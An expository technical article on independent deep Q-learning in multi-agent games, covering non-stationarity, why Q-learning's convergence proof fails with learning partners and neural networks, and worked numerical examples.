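# Independent Deep Q-Learning in Multi-Agent Games: Non-Stationarity, Missing Convergence Guarantees and the Empirical Record

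## How independent deep Q-learners work and why their target moves

Independent deep Q-learning is a method for training several agents that act in the same game. Each agent has a neural network that estimates how much reward each possible action will bring. Each agent trains its network on its own experience, using an algorithm designed for a single agent. The algorithm does not model the other agents separately, so it treats their behavior as part of the environment.

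Independent deep Q-learning is a form of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error from numerical rewards. Its weakness is that each agent's environment keeps changing because the other agents are learning too. The proof that the single-agent algorithm finds the best behaviour assumes an environment that does not change. Researchers have used the method anyway, most famously to train two networks to play the Atari game Pong, and it remains a common baseline for more elaborate methods.

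### A single learner in a fixed environment

A Markov decision process (MDP) models one agent in an environment with a set of states, a set of actions and two rules. The transition rule $P(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and the reward rule $R(s, a, s')$ gives the reward for that step. Neither rule depends on earlier states or actions, and neither changes over time. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, in each state. The agent aims to maximize its expected discounted reward, which is the expected sum of all future rewards after multiplying a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1.

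The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) uses the example of a Mars rover returning to base. From the start, the rover can drive right, straight down a steep slope, and either reach the base (reward 10) or crash (reward −10) with equal probability. It can instead drive left, on a longer road past two sites, where it receives a reward of −1 for each of the first two days and risks getting stuck (reward −3) before it collects the 10.

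The Q-function puts a number on each choice. $Q^*(s, a)$ is the expected discounted reward of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards, and it satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\bigr]$$

For the rover, driving right is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0. Driving left leads to the first site with probability 0.9, at a cost of 1, and to a stranded rover with probability 0.1, at a cost of 3. From the first site onwards the best possible play is worth 6.2. With $\gamma$ = 0.95, driving left is therefore worth 0.9 × (−1 + 0.95 × 6.2) − 0.1 × 3, or about 4.1, and the rover should go left. (At $\gamma$ = 0.5 distant rewards shrink so much that driving right becomes the better choice.)

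Someone who knows both rules can compute all this in advance. A learning agent does not know them. Q-learning has the agent keep a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$ and correct one entry after every step, using only the state it was in, the action it took, the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\bigr]$$

The expression $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ is the target. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far each update moves the old estimate towards the target, so at $\alpha = 0.1$ it moves a tenth of the way. The target itself includes the agent's current estimate for the next state, which is called bootstrapping. Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that the estimates still converge to $Q^*$ in an MDP, under conditions on exploration and the learning rate.

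The agent also has to try actions that look bad, because its estimates might be wrong. The usual method is ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise picks the action with the highest estimated value. Programmers commonly start ε at 1 and lower it to a small value such as 0.05 during training.

### From a table to a deep Q-network

A table needs an entry for every action in every state, and the number of states explodes quickly. Albrecht and colleagues work with a foraging game in which agents walk around a grid and collect items. One version, with an 11 by 11 grid, two agents and two items, has 42,602 states. On a 15 by 15 grid with random starting positions and skill levels the count reaches about five billion. A deep Q-network (DQN), which Mnih and colleagues presented in 2015, replaces the table with a neural network $Q(s,a;\theta)$,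 where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights. The network can produce sensible estimates for states that the agent has never visited. Training minimises the average squared gap between estimate and target over a batch of $B$ transitions:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{k=1}^{B}\Bigl(r_k + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s'_k,a';\theta^-) - Q(s_k,a_k;\theta)\Bigr)^2$$

If $s'_k$ ends the game, the target is just $r_k$.

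Correcting one entry in a table leaves the others unchanged, but changing a network's weights shifts the estimates for many states at once, including the estimate inside the target. The network's own corrections can therefore push the target away from its estimate. Two additions keep training stable. One is the target network, a copy of the Q-network whose weights, written $\theta^-$ in the formula, stay frozen for a set number of updates before being refreshed. This keeps the bootstrapped part of the target fixed between refreshes.

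The replay memory addresses a different problem. Consecutive steps in a game are similar, so a network that trains on them in order fits the most recent ones and loses what it learned earlier. Albrecht and colleagues give the example of a spaceship that approaches its landing site from the right for several games in a row, then has to land from the left with estimates that suit only the right-hand side. The agent therefore stores its transitions in a large memory, where new ones replace the oldest once it is full, and trains on random samples from it. The agent can also use each transition several times, which makes better use of its experience.

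Albrecht and colleagues tested all four combinations of using or omitting the target network and the replay memory on a small single-agent version of the foraging game, with five runs of each. Without either, learning was slow and unstable. The target network alone brought no notable improvement, and the replay memory alone raised returns slightly in some runs. Only with both did returns rise quickly and steadily to near-optimal levels. Although this was one small task, the result explains why people who move to several agents are reluctant to give up either part, even though the replay memory then holds old transitions that reflect how opponents and partners behaved before they changed.

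### Several agents in one game

With more than one agent, the model becomes a Markov game, also known as a stochastic game. In the standard definition, given in Zhang, Yang and Başar's (2019) survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, all agents observe the state and choose their actions simultaneously. The transition rule and each agent $i$'s reward rule $R_i$ both depend on the joint action, which is the list of all the agents' actions. In a fully cooperative game, every agent has the same reward rule. In a two-player zero-sum game, one agent's gain is the other's loss. All other games are called mixed.

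In a multi-agent game, the best policy for one agent depends on what the others do, so researchers usually replace the single-agent idea of an optimal policy with a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing only its own. A game may have several equilibria, some much better for every agent than others. In two-player zero-sum games, researchers often measure how far a policy is from equilibrium by its exploitability, which is how much an opponent could gain by playing a best response to it and is zero at equilibrium.

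"Convergence" can mean that the Q-values settle, that the current policies settle, or that only the average of past play settles while the current policies keep cycling. In each case, the result need not be an equilibrium. Albrecht and colleagues point out that returns can level off during training even when the policies meet none of the formal definitions of convergence to a solution.

In a cooperative game, training one central controller to pick the joint action avoids the moving-target problem by turning the game back into an MDP. However, the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. $N$ agents with $m$ actions each have $m^N$ joint actions, so three foragers with six actions each have 216. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of ten agents with five actions each, which have 9,765,625 joint actions. Ten separate learners would need only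 five estimates each per state, or fifty in total.

A central controller also needs every agent's observations and a channel to send orders back, which scattered robots may not have. It needs a single reward to maximise, and when the agents' interests differ, there may be no way to combine their rewards that leads to an equilibrium.

Independent Q-learning (often abbreviated IQL, a name it shares with an unrelated method) avoids all of these obstacles. Each agent runs Q-learning on its own actions and rewards and treats the other agents as part of the environment. In the deep version, each agent runs a DQN. When the agents see only part of the state, each network takes its own agent's observation history as input. Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, note that this approach suits partial observability because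 every policy is designed from the start to use only local information. Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, adds that this kind of decentralised training makes the fewest assumptions and is the only option when the agents have no joint training phase before they start work.

Albrecht and colleagues compared independent Q-learning with a central learner by training two agents to forage on an 11 by 11 grid, where one item took both agents to lift. Over 50 runs, the independent agents learned faster because each had only 6 actions to explore in each state, while the central learner had 36. Both methods ended with the best possible joint plan, which takes 13 steps. Independent learners can therefore succeed despite moving targets, at least in a small cooperative task that always starts from the same position.

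### Tan's hunters

Later papers trace independent Q-learning to Tan (1993), *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a conference paper that tested whether agents that cooperate outperform agents that do not communicate while learning. The agents were hunters chasing randomly moving prey on a grid. Each hunter sensed only the relative position of the nearest prey within a limited visual field, and it received a reward for a capture and a small penalty for every other move. Each learned with ordinary tabular Q-learning. Tan used the independent hunters as a baseline for comparison with hunters who cooperated in three ways.

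Hunters who shared what they sensed did better when their visual fields were deep enough. When the fields were shallow, they learned more slowly because a scout could not keep a prey in view for long. Hunters who shared a policy or records of successful hunts learned faster but reached the same final performance as independent hunters. The large gap appeared in joint tasks, which required two hunters to capture one prey. In these tasks, the independent hunters' performance fluctuated around a poor level, while hunters who could locate each other started slowly but eventually did much better.

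Tan attributed the failure to the fact that independent hunters "ignore each other", meaning they could not tell a nearby partner from a distant one. The simplest remedy was to add the partner's position to what each hunter sensed. Those hunters still kept their own Q-values and learned from their own rewards, so by the present-day definition they were still independent learners. The joint-task result therefore reflects a lack of information at least as much as any harm from learning at the same time.

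### What the other agents do to the environment

Take one agent, $i$, and hold the policies of all the others fixed. Write $a_{-i}$ for the actions of the others and $\pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)$ for the probability that they choose them in state $s$, which is the product of their individual probabilities. The rules that agent $i$ faces are then averages over what the others might do:

$$R_i^{\pi_{-i}}(s,a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\; R_i(s,a_i,a_{-i})$$

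$$P_i^{\pi_{-i}}(s'\mid s,a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\; P(s'\mid s,a_i,a_{-i})$$

These two rules make up an ordinary MDP, the induced MDP of agent $i$. Its optimal policy is agent $i$'s best response to the others, and Q-learning can search for it in the usual way. According to Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, an independent learner faces an MDP when its opponents are frozen, but not during a training run in which all agents change at once.

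In these formulas, the game's own rules, $R_i$ and $P$, stay fixed while the weights $\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)$ change. Foerster and colleagues identify this term as the non-stationary part of the equation that each learner is trying to solve. Non-stationarity means that the rules an agent faces change over time. When agents see only part of the state, the others act on histories of observations that agent $i$ cannot see, so the averages must also run over those hidden histories, and several more terms come to depend indirectly on the others' policies.

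*A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) distinguishes multi-agent non-stationarity from the single-agent kind, in which the environment itself causes the change. A road that gets slippery in winter is an example of the single-agent kind. When several agents learn, the changes agent $i$ faces also depend on its own past actions, because the other agents learn from games in which it took part. Albrecht and colleagues conclude that the environment is no longer Markovian from agent $i$'s perspective, because the next state depends on the history of play as well as the present state and action.

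### Three moving targets

The phrase "moving target" covers three separate movements in independent deep Q-learning, and the remedies differ.

The agent's own bootstrapped estimate moves because the network that produces it is still learning. This happens in every DQN, including one in a single-agent game, and the target network is used to slow the movement.

The other agents' policies change as they learn, and the target network does not help with this. It freezes the agent's estimate of the next state's value, but the reward and the next state still depend on how the other agents behave at that moment.

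The programmer lowers the other agents' exploration rate ε on a schedule. An ε-greedy agent with $m$ actions plays the action with the highest Q-value with probability 1 − ε + ε/$m$ and each of the others with probability ε/$m$, so its policy changes as ε falls even if its Q-values don't. This change is at least predictable, and it stops when the schedule ends.

A small game shows how the last two differ from the first. Two agents each repeatedly choose A or B and share a payoff of 10 if both play A, 5 if both play B, and 0 otherwise.

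| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays A** | 10 | 0 |
| **Agent plays B** | 0 | 5 |

Every round ends with the payoff, so there is no next state to bootstrap from, and the Q-value of an action is its expected payoff. If the partner plays A with probability $p$, then A has Q-value 10$p$ and B has Q-value 5(1 − $p$). The two are equal at $p$ = 1/3.

Suppose the partner initially plays A with probability 0.8, so A is worth 8 and B is worth 1. If the partner's learning lowers that probability to 0.3, A is worth 3 and B is worth 3.5, so B becomes the better action even though the payoffs haven't changed. An agent that kept playing A would see its average payoff fall from 8 to 3. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) makes the general point that an agent's expected return can change through other agents' updates even when the game and the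 agent's own policy stay fixed.

The agent's estimates lag behind. Say its estimate for A stood at the correct value of 8 when the partner changed, and its learning rate is 0.1. Each time it plays A, the estimate closes a tenth of the gap to 3, so after $n$ such updates it stands, in expectation, at 3 + 5 × 0.9ⁿ. It takes 22 updates to fall below 3.5, the new value of B. (Actual payoffs are 0 or 10, so in a real run the estimate jitters by about 1 in either direction and may cross sooner or later than that.)

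B is actually worth 3.5, but the agent still estimates it at 1 and can correct that estimate only by playing B. The estimate needs 16 updates to rise above 3. With ε = 0.1, the agent plays a random action in one round out of ten, and half of those are B, so it tries B once in 20 rounds on average. The agent would therefore take about 320 rounds to switch, and only if the partner stays at 0.3 throughout.

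A partner that is also learning keeps updating its estimates during those 320 rounds. The agent is still playing A 95% of the time, so A is worth 9.5 to the partner and B only 0.25. The partner's experience therefore pushes it back towards A while the agent's experience pushes the agent towards B. Which of them switches first depends on their learning rates, exploration rates and initial estimates. The agent's slow learning may turn out to help, because the partner could return to A before the agent leaves it.

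A change in the partner's exploration rate can change an agent's best action even if the partner learns nothing. Suppose the partner always prefers B while its ε falls from 1 to 0.05, the range Albrecht and colleagues used for their foragers. At ε = 1 the partner plays A half the time, so A is worth 5 and B is worth 2.5. At ε = 0.05 it plays A in one round out of 40, so A is worth 0.25 and B is worth 4.875. The best action changes from A to B when ε drops below 2/3, so an agent that learned quickly in the early, random phase has learned to prefer A, which is now the wrong action.

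### Separate networks and shared ones

So far each agent has had its own network. Much of the published work called independent learning instead uses parameter sharing, in which one network serves all the agents and trains on all their experience. The label "independent" survives because each agent still picks its own action from its own observations, and no part of the method uses the joint action. But the agents are no longer separate during training. Amato lists parameter sharing among the ways of adding centralised information to independent learners, and in 1993 Tan classed two hunters that shared a single policy as cooperating.

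The appeal is economy. The number of weights stays the same however many agents there are, and each update draws on more, and more varied, experience. Albrecht and colleagues tested this on a small foraging grid where two agents had to lift one item together. Agents with shared weights needed fewer steps to learn, though all the variants reached a similar level in the end. (They used an actor-critic method there, which trains a policy directly, so the size of the effect need not carry over to Q-learning.)

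When agents share one network, they behave the same way given the same input. This works if the best plan has every agent act alike, but not if two agents must go to two different landmarks. A common fix is to give the network each agent's number as an extra input, so that the agents can behave differently. Albrecht and colleagues caution that this may not be enough in practice, because a single network may lack the capacity to represent several distinct strategies. They also describe an intermediate arrangement in which the agents keep separate networks and share only the replay memory.

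Parameter sharing also changes the moving-target problem. Suppose both agents in the A/B game act on the same estimates, with ε = 0.1, so they always prefer the same action. If they prefer A, then A is worth 9.5 and B 0.25. If they prefer B, then B is worth 4.75 and A 0.5. Either preference is self-reinforcing, including the worse one. With two separate networks, one agent may prefer A while the other prefers B, and they then earn nothing in about nine rounds out of ten until one of them switches. The partner still changes under parameter sharing, but its changes are tied to the learner's own, and much of the trouble in the example came from the two agents changing at different times.

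A good result for shared networks is therefore weak evidence about separate ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* observes that independent learning often works surprisingly well when the agents are alike, share parameters and receive frequent rewards. *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* (2026) is a typical case. Its users share one reward, a single network handles any number of them, and training converges although the stationarity assumption fails. The next state in that system does not depend on anyone's actions, so the bootstrapped part of the target does not affect the choice of action. In such a system, two of the target's three movements are milder than in a game between rivals with separate networks, and the third is practically gone.

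## Why the convergence proof for Q-learning does not carry over

The convergence proof for Q-learning does not cover two deep Q-networks that learn by playing each other, for two separate reasons. Each network's environment changes as the other learns, and a neural network replaces the table that the proof assumes. The changing environment causes trouble even for tabular learners, so the tabular case comes first.

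### The theorem and its conditions

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that a Q-learner's estimates converge to $Q^*$ with probability 1 if four conditions hold:

- The agent acts in a single MDP with finitely many states and actions, and the rules of that MDP never change.
- The rewards have a maximum size.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- The learning rates shrink, but not too fast. If $\alpha_k$ is the rate that the agent uses the $k$-th time it tries action $a$ in state $s$, then for every such pair

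$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\alpha_k = \infty \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\alpha_k^2 < \infty$$

The infinite first sum lets the agent correct any initial error in its estimates, and the finite second sum makes the effect of random noise in the rewards and transitions die out. The rate $1/(k+1)$ satisfies both conditions and makes each estimate the average of the initial guess and all the targets so far. A constant rate such as 0.1 fails the second condition, so in a noisy environment the estimates never stop fluctuating around $Q^*$.

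Watkins and Dayan admit that the visiting condition is strong but point out that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker one. They also note that the agent's experiences need not be consecutive, so in a fixed environment an agent can learn from old steps as well as new ones.

### Why the estimates converge

The Bellman operator $T$ takes a table $Q$ and returns the table of expected targets $TQ$. Each entry of $TQ$ is the right-hand side of the Bellman optimality equation with $Q$ in place of $Q^*$.

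$Q^*$ is the one table that $T$ leaves unchanged, its fixed point. Take any two tables $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, and write $\lVert Q_1 - Q_2\rVert$ for the largest gap between matching entries. Both tables go through the same rewards. The highest entries in the next state differ by no more than the largest gap, averaging over next states cannot widen it, and the discount factor then shrinks it. So

$$\lVert TQ_1 - TQ_2\rVert \le \gamma\,\lVert Q_1 - Q_2\rVert$$

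Such an operator is called a contraction. If the second table is $Q^*$, each application of $T$ multiplies the remaining error by at most $\gamma$. At $\gamma$ = 0.9, 44 applications leave less than 1% of the original error.

An agent that does not know the rules cannot apply $T$. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) describes Q-learning as a "data-driven stochastic variant" of the same iteration. The target that the agent sees equals $(TQ)(s,a)$ plus noise with mean zero. The contraction pulls the estimates towards $Q^*$, and the learning-rate conditions make the noise average out.

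Watkins and Dayan's own proof instead uses an imaginary card game. Each card records one step the agent has taken, with its state, action, reward, next state and learning rate, and the newest card is on top. To play action $a$ in state $s$, the player goes down the deck to the first card that records this pair and tosses a biased coin, which lands heads with a probability equal to the card's learning rate. On heads, the player collects the reward, moves to the next state on the card and continues with only the cards underneath. On tails, the player discards the card and looks for the next match. The bottom card holds the agent's initial estimates.

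The highest expected discounted reward in this card game equals the agent's current estimate $Q(s,a)$. Every card is an unbiased sample of the same fixed rules, so as the deck grows, the game's probabilities approach those of the real environment and the estimates approach $Q^*$.

When the other agents are also learning, the cards are samples of different rules, because each reflects how the others behaved when the agent drew it. At the rate $1/(k+1)$, every matching card is equally likely to be the one in play, so the card game approaches an average over all the others' past behaviour. In the A/B game again, two agents earn 10 if both play A and 5 if both play B. Suppose the agent has tried A 1,000 times against a partner who plays it with probability 0.8, and estimates its value at 8. The partner's probability then falls to 0.3, so A is worth 3 and B 3.5. At the rate $1/(k+1)$, the estimate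 for A needs about 9,000 more tries to fall below 3.5, compared with 22 at a constant 0.1. The condition that removes noise in a fixed environment therefore also makes the agent slow to adjust when its partner changes.

### Chasing a moving fixed point

The contraction argument fails in the same way. Agent $i$'s transition and reward rules are averages over the other agents' policies, so its operator changes whenever those policies do. Let $T_t$ be the operator at step $t$ and $Q^*_t$ its fixed point. Each $T_t$ is still a contraction and pulls the estimates towards $Q^*_t$, but the fixed point has moved by the next step. Arslan and Yüksel (2015), in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*, call this the main obstacle to the convergence of Q-learning in games.

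The agent's own policy also changes during learning, but this does no comparable harm, because $T$ takes a maximum over the agent's actions and so does not depend on how the agent behaves. *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies* (2025) bounds the convergence rate of a single Q-learner whose behaviour keeps changing with its estimates.

How far behind can the estimates fall? The simplest case is an agent that updates its whole table at once and sees the exact expected targets, without noise:

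$$Q_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,Q_t + \alpha\,T_tQ_t$$

Let $e_t = \lVert Q_t - Q^*_t\rVert$ be the error at step $t$. Since $T_t$ leaves $Q^*_t$ unchanged and contracts by $\gamma$,

$$\lVert Q_{t+1} - Q^*_t\rVert \le (1-\alpha)\,e_t + \alpha\gamma\,e_t = \bigl[1-\alpha(1-\gamma)\bigr]\,e_t$$

If the fixed point then moves by at most $d$, the new error is at most $[1-\alpha(1-\gamma)]\,e_t + d$. Repeating this step and adding up the geometric series gives

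$$e_t \le \bigl[1-\alpha(1-\gamma)\bigr]^t e_0 + \frac{d}{\alpha(1-\gamma)}$$

The initial error fades, and the lasting error is at most $d/(\alpha(1-\gamma))$. With $\alpha$ = 0.1 and $\gamma$ = 0.9, each update removes only 1% of the error, so the lasting error can reach 100$d$.

No tighter bound holds in general, because a very simple environment reaches this one. It has a single state, a single action and a reward that rises by 0.001 per step. At $\gamma$ = 0.9 the true value rises by 0.01 per step, and the estimate ends up exactly 1 below it.

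A lasting error need not reduce the agent's reward, though, because the agent only has to rank its actions correctly. If no estimate is off by more than 100$d$, the agent picks the best action whenever its true value exceeds the runner-up's by more than 200$d$. An independent learner can therefore play well even if its Q-values never converge.

The size of $d$ depends on how strongly $Q^*$ reacts to the others' behaviour. Csáji and Monostori (2008) proved in *Value Function Based Reinforcement Learning in Changing Markovian Environments* that changing the reward rule by $\delta$ moves $Q^*$ by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. If the absolute changes in the next-state probabilities sum to at most $\eta$ for each state and action, and no reward exceeds $R_{\max}$, then $Q^*$ moves by at most $\gamma R_{\max}\,\eta/(1-\gamma)^2$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, these bounds are $10\delta$ and $90R_{\max}\,\eta$.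 With rewards of up to 1, a partner whose learning shifts those probabilities by a total of 0.0001 per update can move $Q^*$ by up to 0.009 each time, which allows a lasting error of up to 0.9.

Csáji and Monostori also analyzed ordinary Q-learning, with noise and shrinking learning rates, in an environment that keeps changing but stays close to one fixed "base" MDP. If in the long run $Q^*_t$ stays within $\rho$ of the base MDP's $Q^*$, the estimates end up within $4\rho/(1-\gamma)$ of that $Q^*$, or 40$\rho$ at $\gamma$ = 0.9. If the changes die out, $\rho$ is zero and the estimates converge. *Choice-Model-Assisted Q-learning for Delayed-Feedback Revenue Management* (2026) includes a similar theorem for an environment whose distance from a fixed MDP shrinks.

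Such results help an independent learner only if the other agents stay near one pattern of behaviour. With rewards between −1 and 1 and $\gamma$ = 0.9, all reasonable Q-values lie between −10 and 10, so no estimate in that range can be off by more than 20. The bound of 40$\rho$ therefore adds nothing once $\rho$ reaches 0.5. Agents that are still learning can easily move each other's values by more than 0.5.

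Csáji and Monostori also warn that when the operator changes between steps, a sequence can move far from its targets even if every step is a contraction. They alternate two contractions on the number line, with fixed points at 1 and −1, each of which multiplies distances by 0.9. Starting at 0, the sequence goes to 1.9, −3.61 and 5.15, and eventually alternates between about −19 and 19. These maps move the estimate to the other side of the fixed point, which a Bellman operator never does (raising every entry of the table cannot lower any target), so the example does not predict what Q-learners will do.

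### Why a smaller learning rate is no cure

The lasting error in the bound grows as $\alpha$ shrinks, which suggests using a large rate, but a larger rate also increases the error from noise. *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (Khodadadian, 2026) bounds the total squared error of a learner that follows a moving target with a constant rate. Its bound includes a noise term that grows with the rate and a lag term that grows as the rate falls. For a steady drift, the lag term is the square of $d/(\alpha(1-\gamma))$ at each step.

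Applied to a one-state problem with $\gamma$ = 0.9, a drift of 0.001 per step and noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each observed target, Khodadadian's bound gives these limits on the typical (root-mean-square) error over a long run:

| Learning rate | Part from noise | Part from lag | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| 0.01 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
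| 0.001 | 0.07 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

The parts combine as squares. The best constant rate in this example is close to 0.03, and it depends on the amount of noise and the speed of the drift, neither of which is available to an independent learner. The trade-off is not specific to Q-learning's update. For one-dimensional targets with Gaussian noise, Khodadadian shows that over a certain range of drift no estimator, even one that uses future observations, can beat a well-chosen constant rate by more than a constant factor.

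The result applies only partly to games because it covers maps without the maximum over actions, and so describes a Q-learner only while its preferred actions stay the same. It also treats the target's movement as given in advance, whereas another learner's policy changes partly in response to what the agent does.

### Small updates, large jumps

Drift can be much larger than 0.001 per step when the other agents are greedy. A greedy agent acts on the ranking of its estimates, and a tiny change can flip that ranking. Suppose the partner in the A/B game explores with ε = 0.1 and estimates A at 3.01 and B at 3.00, so it plays A 95% of the time. It then plays A once, earns nothing, and lowers its estimate for A to 2.71. From the next round on, it plays B 95% of the time. This one ordinary update lowers the value of A for the first agent from 9.5 to 0.5, a change of 9 in $Q^*_t$, and raises the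 value of B from 0.25 to 4.75.

With $d$ = 9 the tracking bound is useless, so we need to consider how often jumps happen. In a longer game with $\alpha$ = 0.1 and $\gamma$ = 0.9, even the noise-free learner needs 69 updates of its whole table to halve the error after a jump and 459 to reduce it to 1%. If the other agents change their policies less often than that, the agent has time to catch up.

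*Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates* (Zhang, Imani and Lan, 2026) studies near-ties in an environment that drifts smoothly. When the agent's own two best actions swap rank, $Q^*$ has a kink but stays continuous, because the two actions are equally good at that moment. A tie in another agent's estimates is worse, because a switch in that agent's action changes the learner's transition and reward functions directly and abruptly.

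Independent learners can still converge when every agent's best action is better than its alternatives by a clear margin. Small errors in the estimates then leave every agent's behaviour unchanged, so each learner faces a fixed problem. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) uses this to prove that solutions with such a margin are stable under ε-greedy Q-learning. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) proves that learners who come close enough to a strict Nash equilibrium (one where any agent that deviates alone does worse) converge with high probability.

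### When the past matters as well as the present

An environment that changes over time can still be modeled as an MDP. If a partner always prefers B and only its exploration rate changes, falling on a schedule, the probabilities of its actions depend only on the round number. Adding the round number to the state makes the problem an MDP again, although one that never returns to the same state.

When a partner also learns, an independent learner's environment can stop being Markovian. *The world of Independent learners is not Markovian* (Laurent, Matignon and Le Fort-Piat, 2011) gives formal conditions for when this happens. It introduces two concepts to do so, "divergent learning paths" and the observability of the effects of others' actions, and illustrates them with a case study. It presents the conditions as a way to understand why existing algorithms fail or succeed.

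The roles of the two concepts are easiest to see in a formula. Let $h$ be everything that agent $i$ has experienced so far. The chance that it next sees state $s'$ and reward $r$ is

$$\Pr(s',r \mid s,a_i,h) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \Pr(a_{-i}\mid s,h)\;\Pr(s',r \mid s,a_i,a_{-i})$$

The environment is Markovian for agent $i$ if the left-hand side does not depend on $h$. The left-hand side depends on $h$ exactly when two possible histories that end in the same state leave the other agents with different policies and that difference affects agent $i$'s rewards or next states.

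In the A/B game, suppose the partner starts with an estimate of 3 for A and 2.9 for B, a learning rate of 0.1 and ε = 0.1. The agent plays A in round 1. If the partner also played A, it earns 10 and raises its estimate for A to 3.7. If it played B, it earns nothing and lowers its estimate for B to 2.61. Either way, it prefers A in round 2. If the agent plays B in round 1 instead, the partner either lowers its estimate for A to 2.7 or raises its estimate for B to 3.11, depending on which it played, and in both cases prefers B in round 2.

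In round 2 the agent is in the same state whichever action it played in round 1, but its expected payoff from playing A is 9.5 if it played A in round 1 and 0.5 if it played B. Adding the round number to the state would not fix this, because the difference comes from how the agent's own earlier action affected the partner. If the agent instead received 4 for A and 1 for B whatever the partner did, the partner's learning would still depend on the agent's round-1 action, but the agent would face an ordinary MDP.

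Losing the Markov property does not by itself make Q-learning diverge. *Adaptive Agent Design* (2026) proves that soft Q-learning, which uses a smoothed maximum, converges almost surely even when the agent's internal state is a non-Markovian summary of the past. The proof does not show that the resulting policy is close to optimal. It also requires long-run averages to settle, and learning opponents may prevent this as well as breaking the Markov property.

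### What still holds

If the other agents' policies converge, including their exploration rates, agent $i$'s operators approach the operator of a single induced MDP. If the theorem's other conditions also hold, agent $i$'s tabular Q-values converge to that MDP's $Q^*$, and its greedy policy becomes a best response to the others' play, including their exploratory moves.

When every agent is learning, the convergence argument becomes circular, because the proof for each agent requires the other agents' policies to settle. Zhang, Yang and Başar call a learner "rational" if it converges to a best response when the other agents' policies are stationary, and "stable" if it converges against a given class of learners. Tabular Q-learning is rational, but the proof does not establish stability against other Q-learners, that is, joint convergence.

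Bowling and Veloso (2011), in *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents*, observe that if best-response learners converge while playing each other, they must have reached a Nash equilibrium, since each is then responding optimally to the rest. They also show why no general proof of joint convergence can exist. A greedy Q-learner ends up with a deterministic policy, and some games have no equilibrium in deterministic policies. In matching pennies, for example, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, so under any pair of deterministic policies the loser would do better by switching.

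The result for matching pennies does not determine what happens in other games. The theorem's conditions are sufficient for convergence but not necessary, so agents can violate them and still converge, as Albrecht and colleagues' two foragers did. Convergence proofs exist for some classes of games. In Arslan and Yüksel's approach, every agent holds its policy constant for long phases, so that each learns in a fixed environment before any of them changes policy. In a game that no theorem covers, the learners may converge, cycle, or play well without converging.

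### The second gap: networks in place of tables

Even a single agent in a fixed MDP loses the convergence guarantee when it replaces its table with a neural network. Watkins and Dayan assumed a table and warned that Q-learning "may not converge correctly for other representations". This is still generally the case, and *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) states that tabular Q-learning provably converges but DQN has no such guarantee without additional assumptions.

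Q-learning can diverge when states share a weight, as an example with two states shows. Each state has one action and there are no rewards, so both true values are 0. State 1 leads to state 2, and state 2 ends the game. Instead of two table entries, the agent has a single weight $w$, and it estimates state 1 at $w$ and state 2 at $2w$. At $\gamma$ = 0.9 the target for state 1 is 0.9 × 2$w$ = 1.8$w$, which is further from 0 than the estimate. With a learning rate of 0.1, each update from state 1 multiplies $w$ by 1.08, and 100 such updates multiply it by about 2,200. The Bellman operator still contracts, but the estimates grow because raising the estimate for state 1 also raises the estimate for state 2, and with it the target.

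A target network only slows this down. If the agent fits the frozen target fully before each refresh, $w$ grows by a factor of 1.8 per refresh. Training on steps from both states helps because each update from state 2 multiplies $w$ by 0.6. On average, $w$ shrinks unless more than five updates in six come from state 1. Whether the estimates converge or diverge therefore depends on which steps the agent trains on, and in a game that depends partly on the other agents.

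Theorists have obtained guarantees by adding assumptions about the data and the network. *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2026), which goes back to a 2008 conference paper, gives conditions under which Q-learning converges when its estimates are linear in the weights. It assumes that a fixed policy generates the data and that the states visited settle into a steady distribution. For deep networks, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2023 proof by Zhang and others that covers DQN with replay memory and ε-greedy exploration. The error falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the size of the replay memory, so halving the error takes four times as much data. The proof assumes "realizability", meaning that some setting of the network's weights reproduces the true Q-function exactly.

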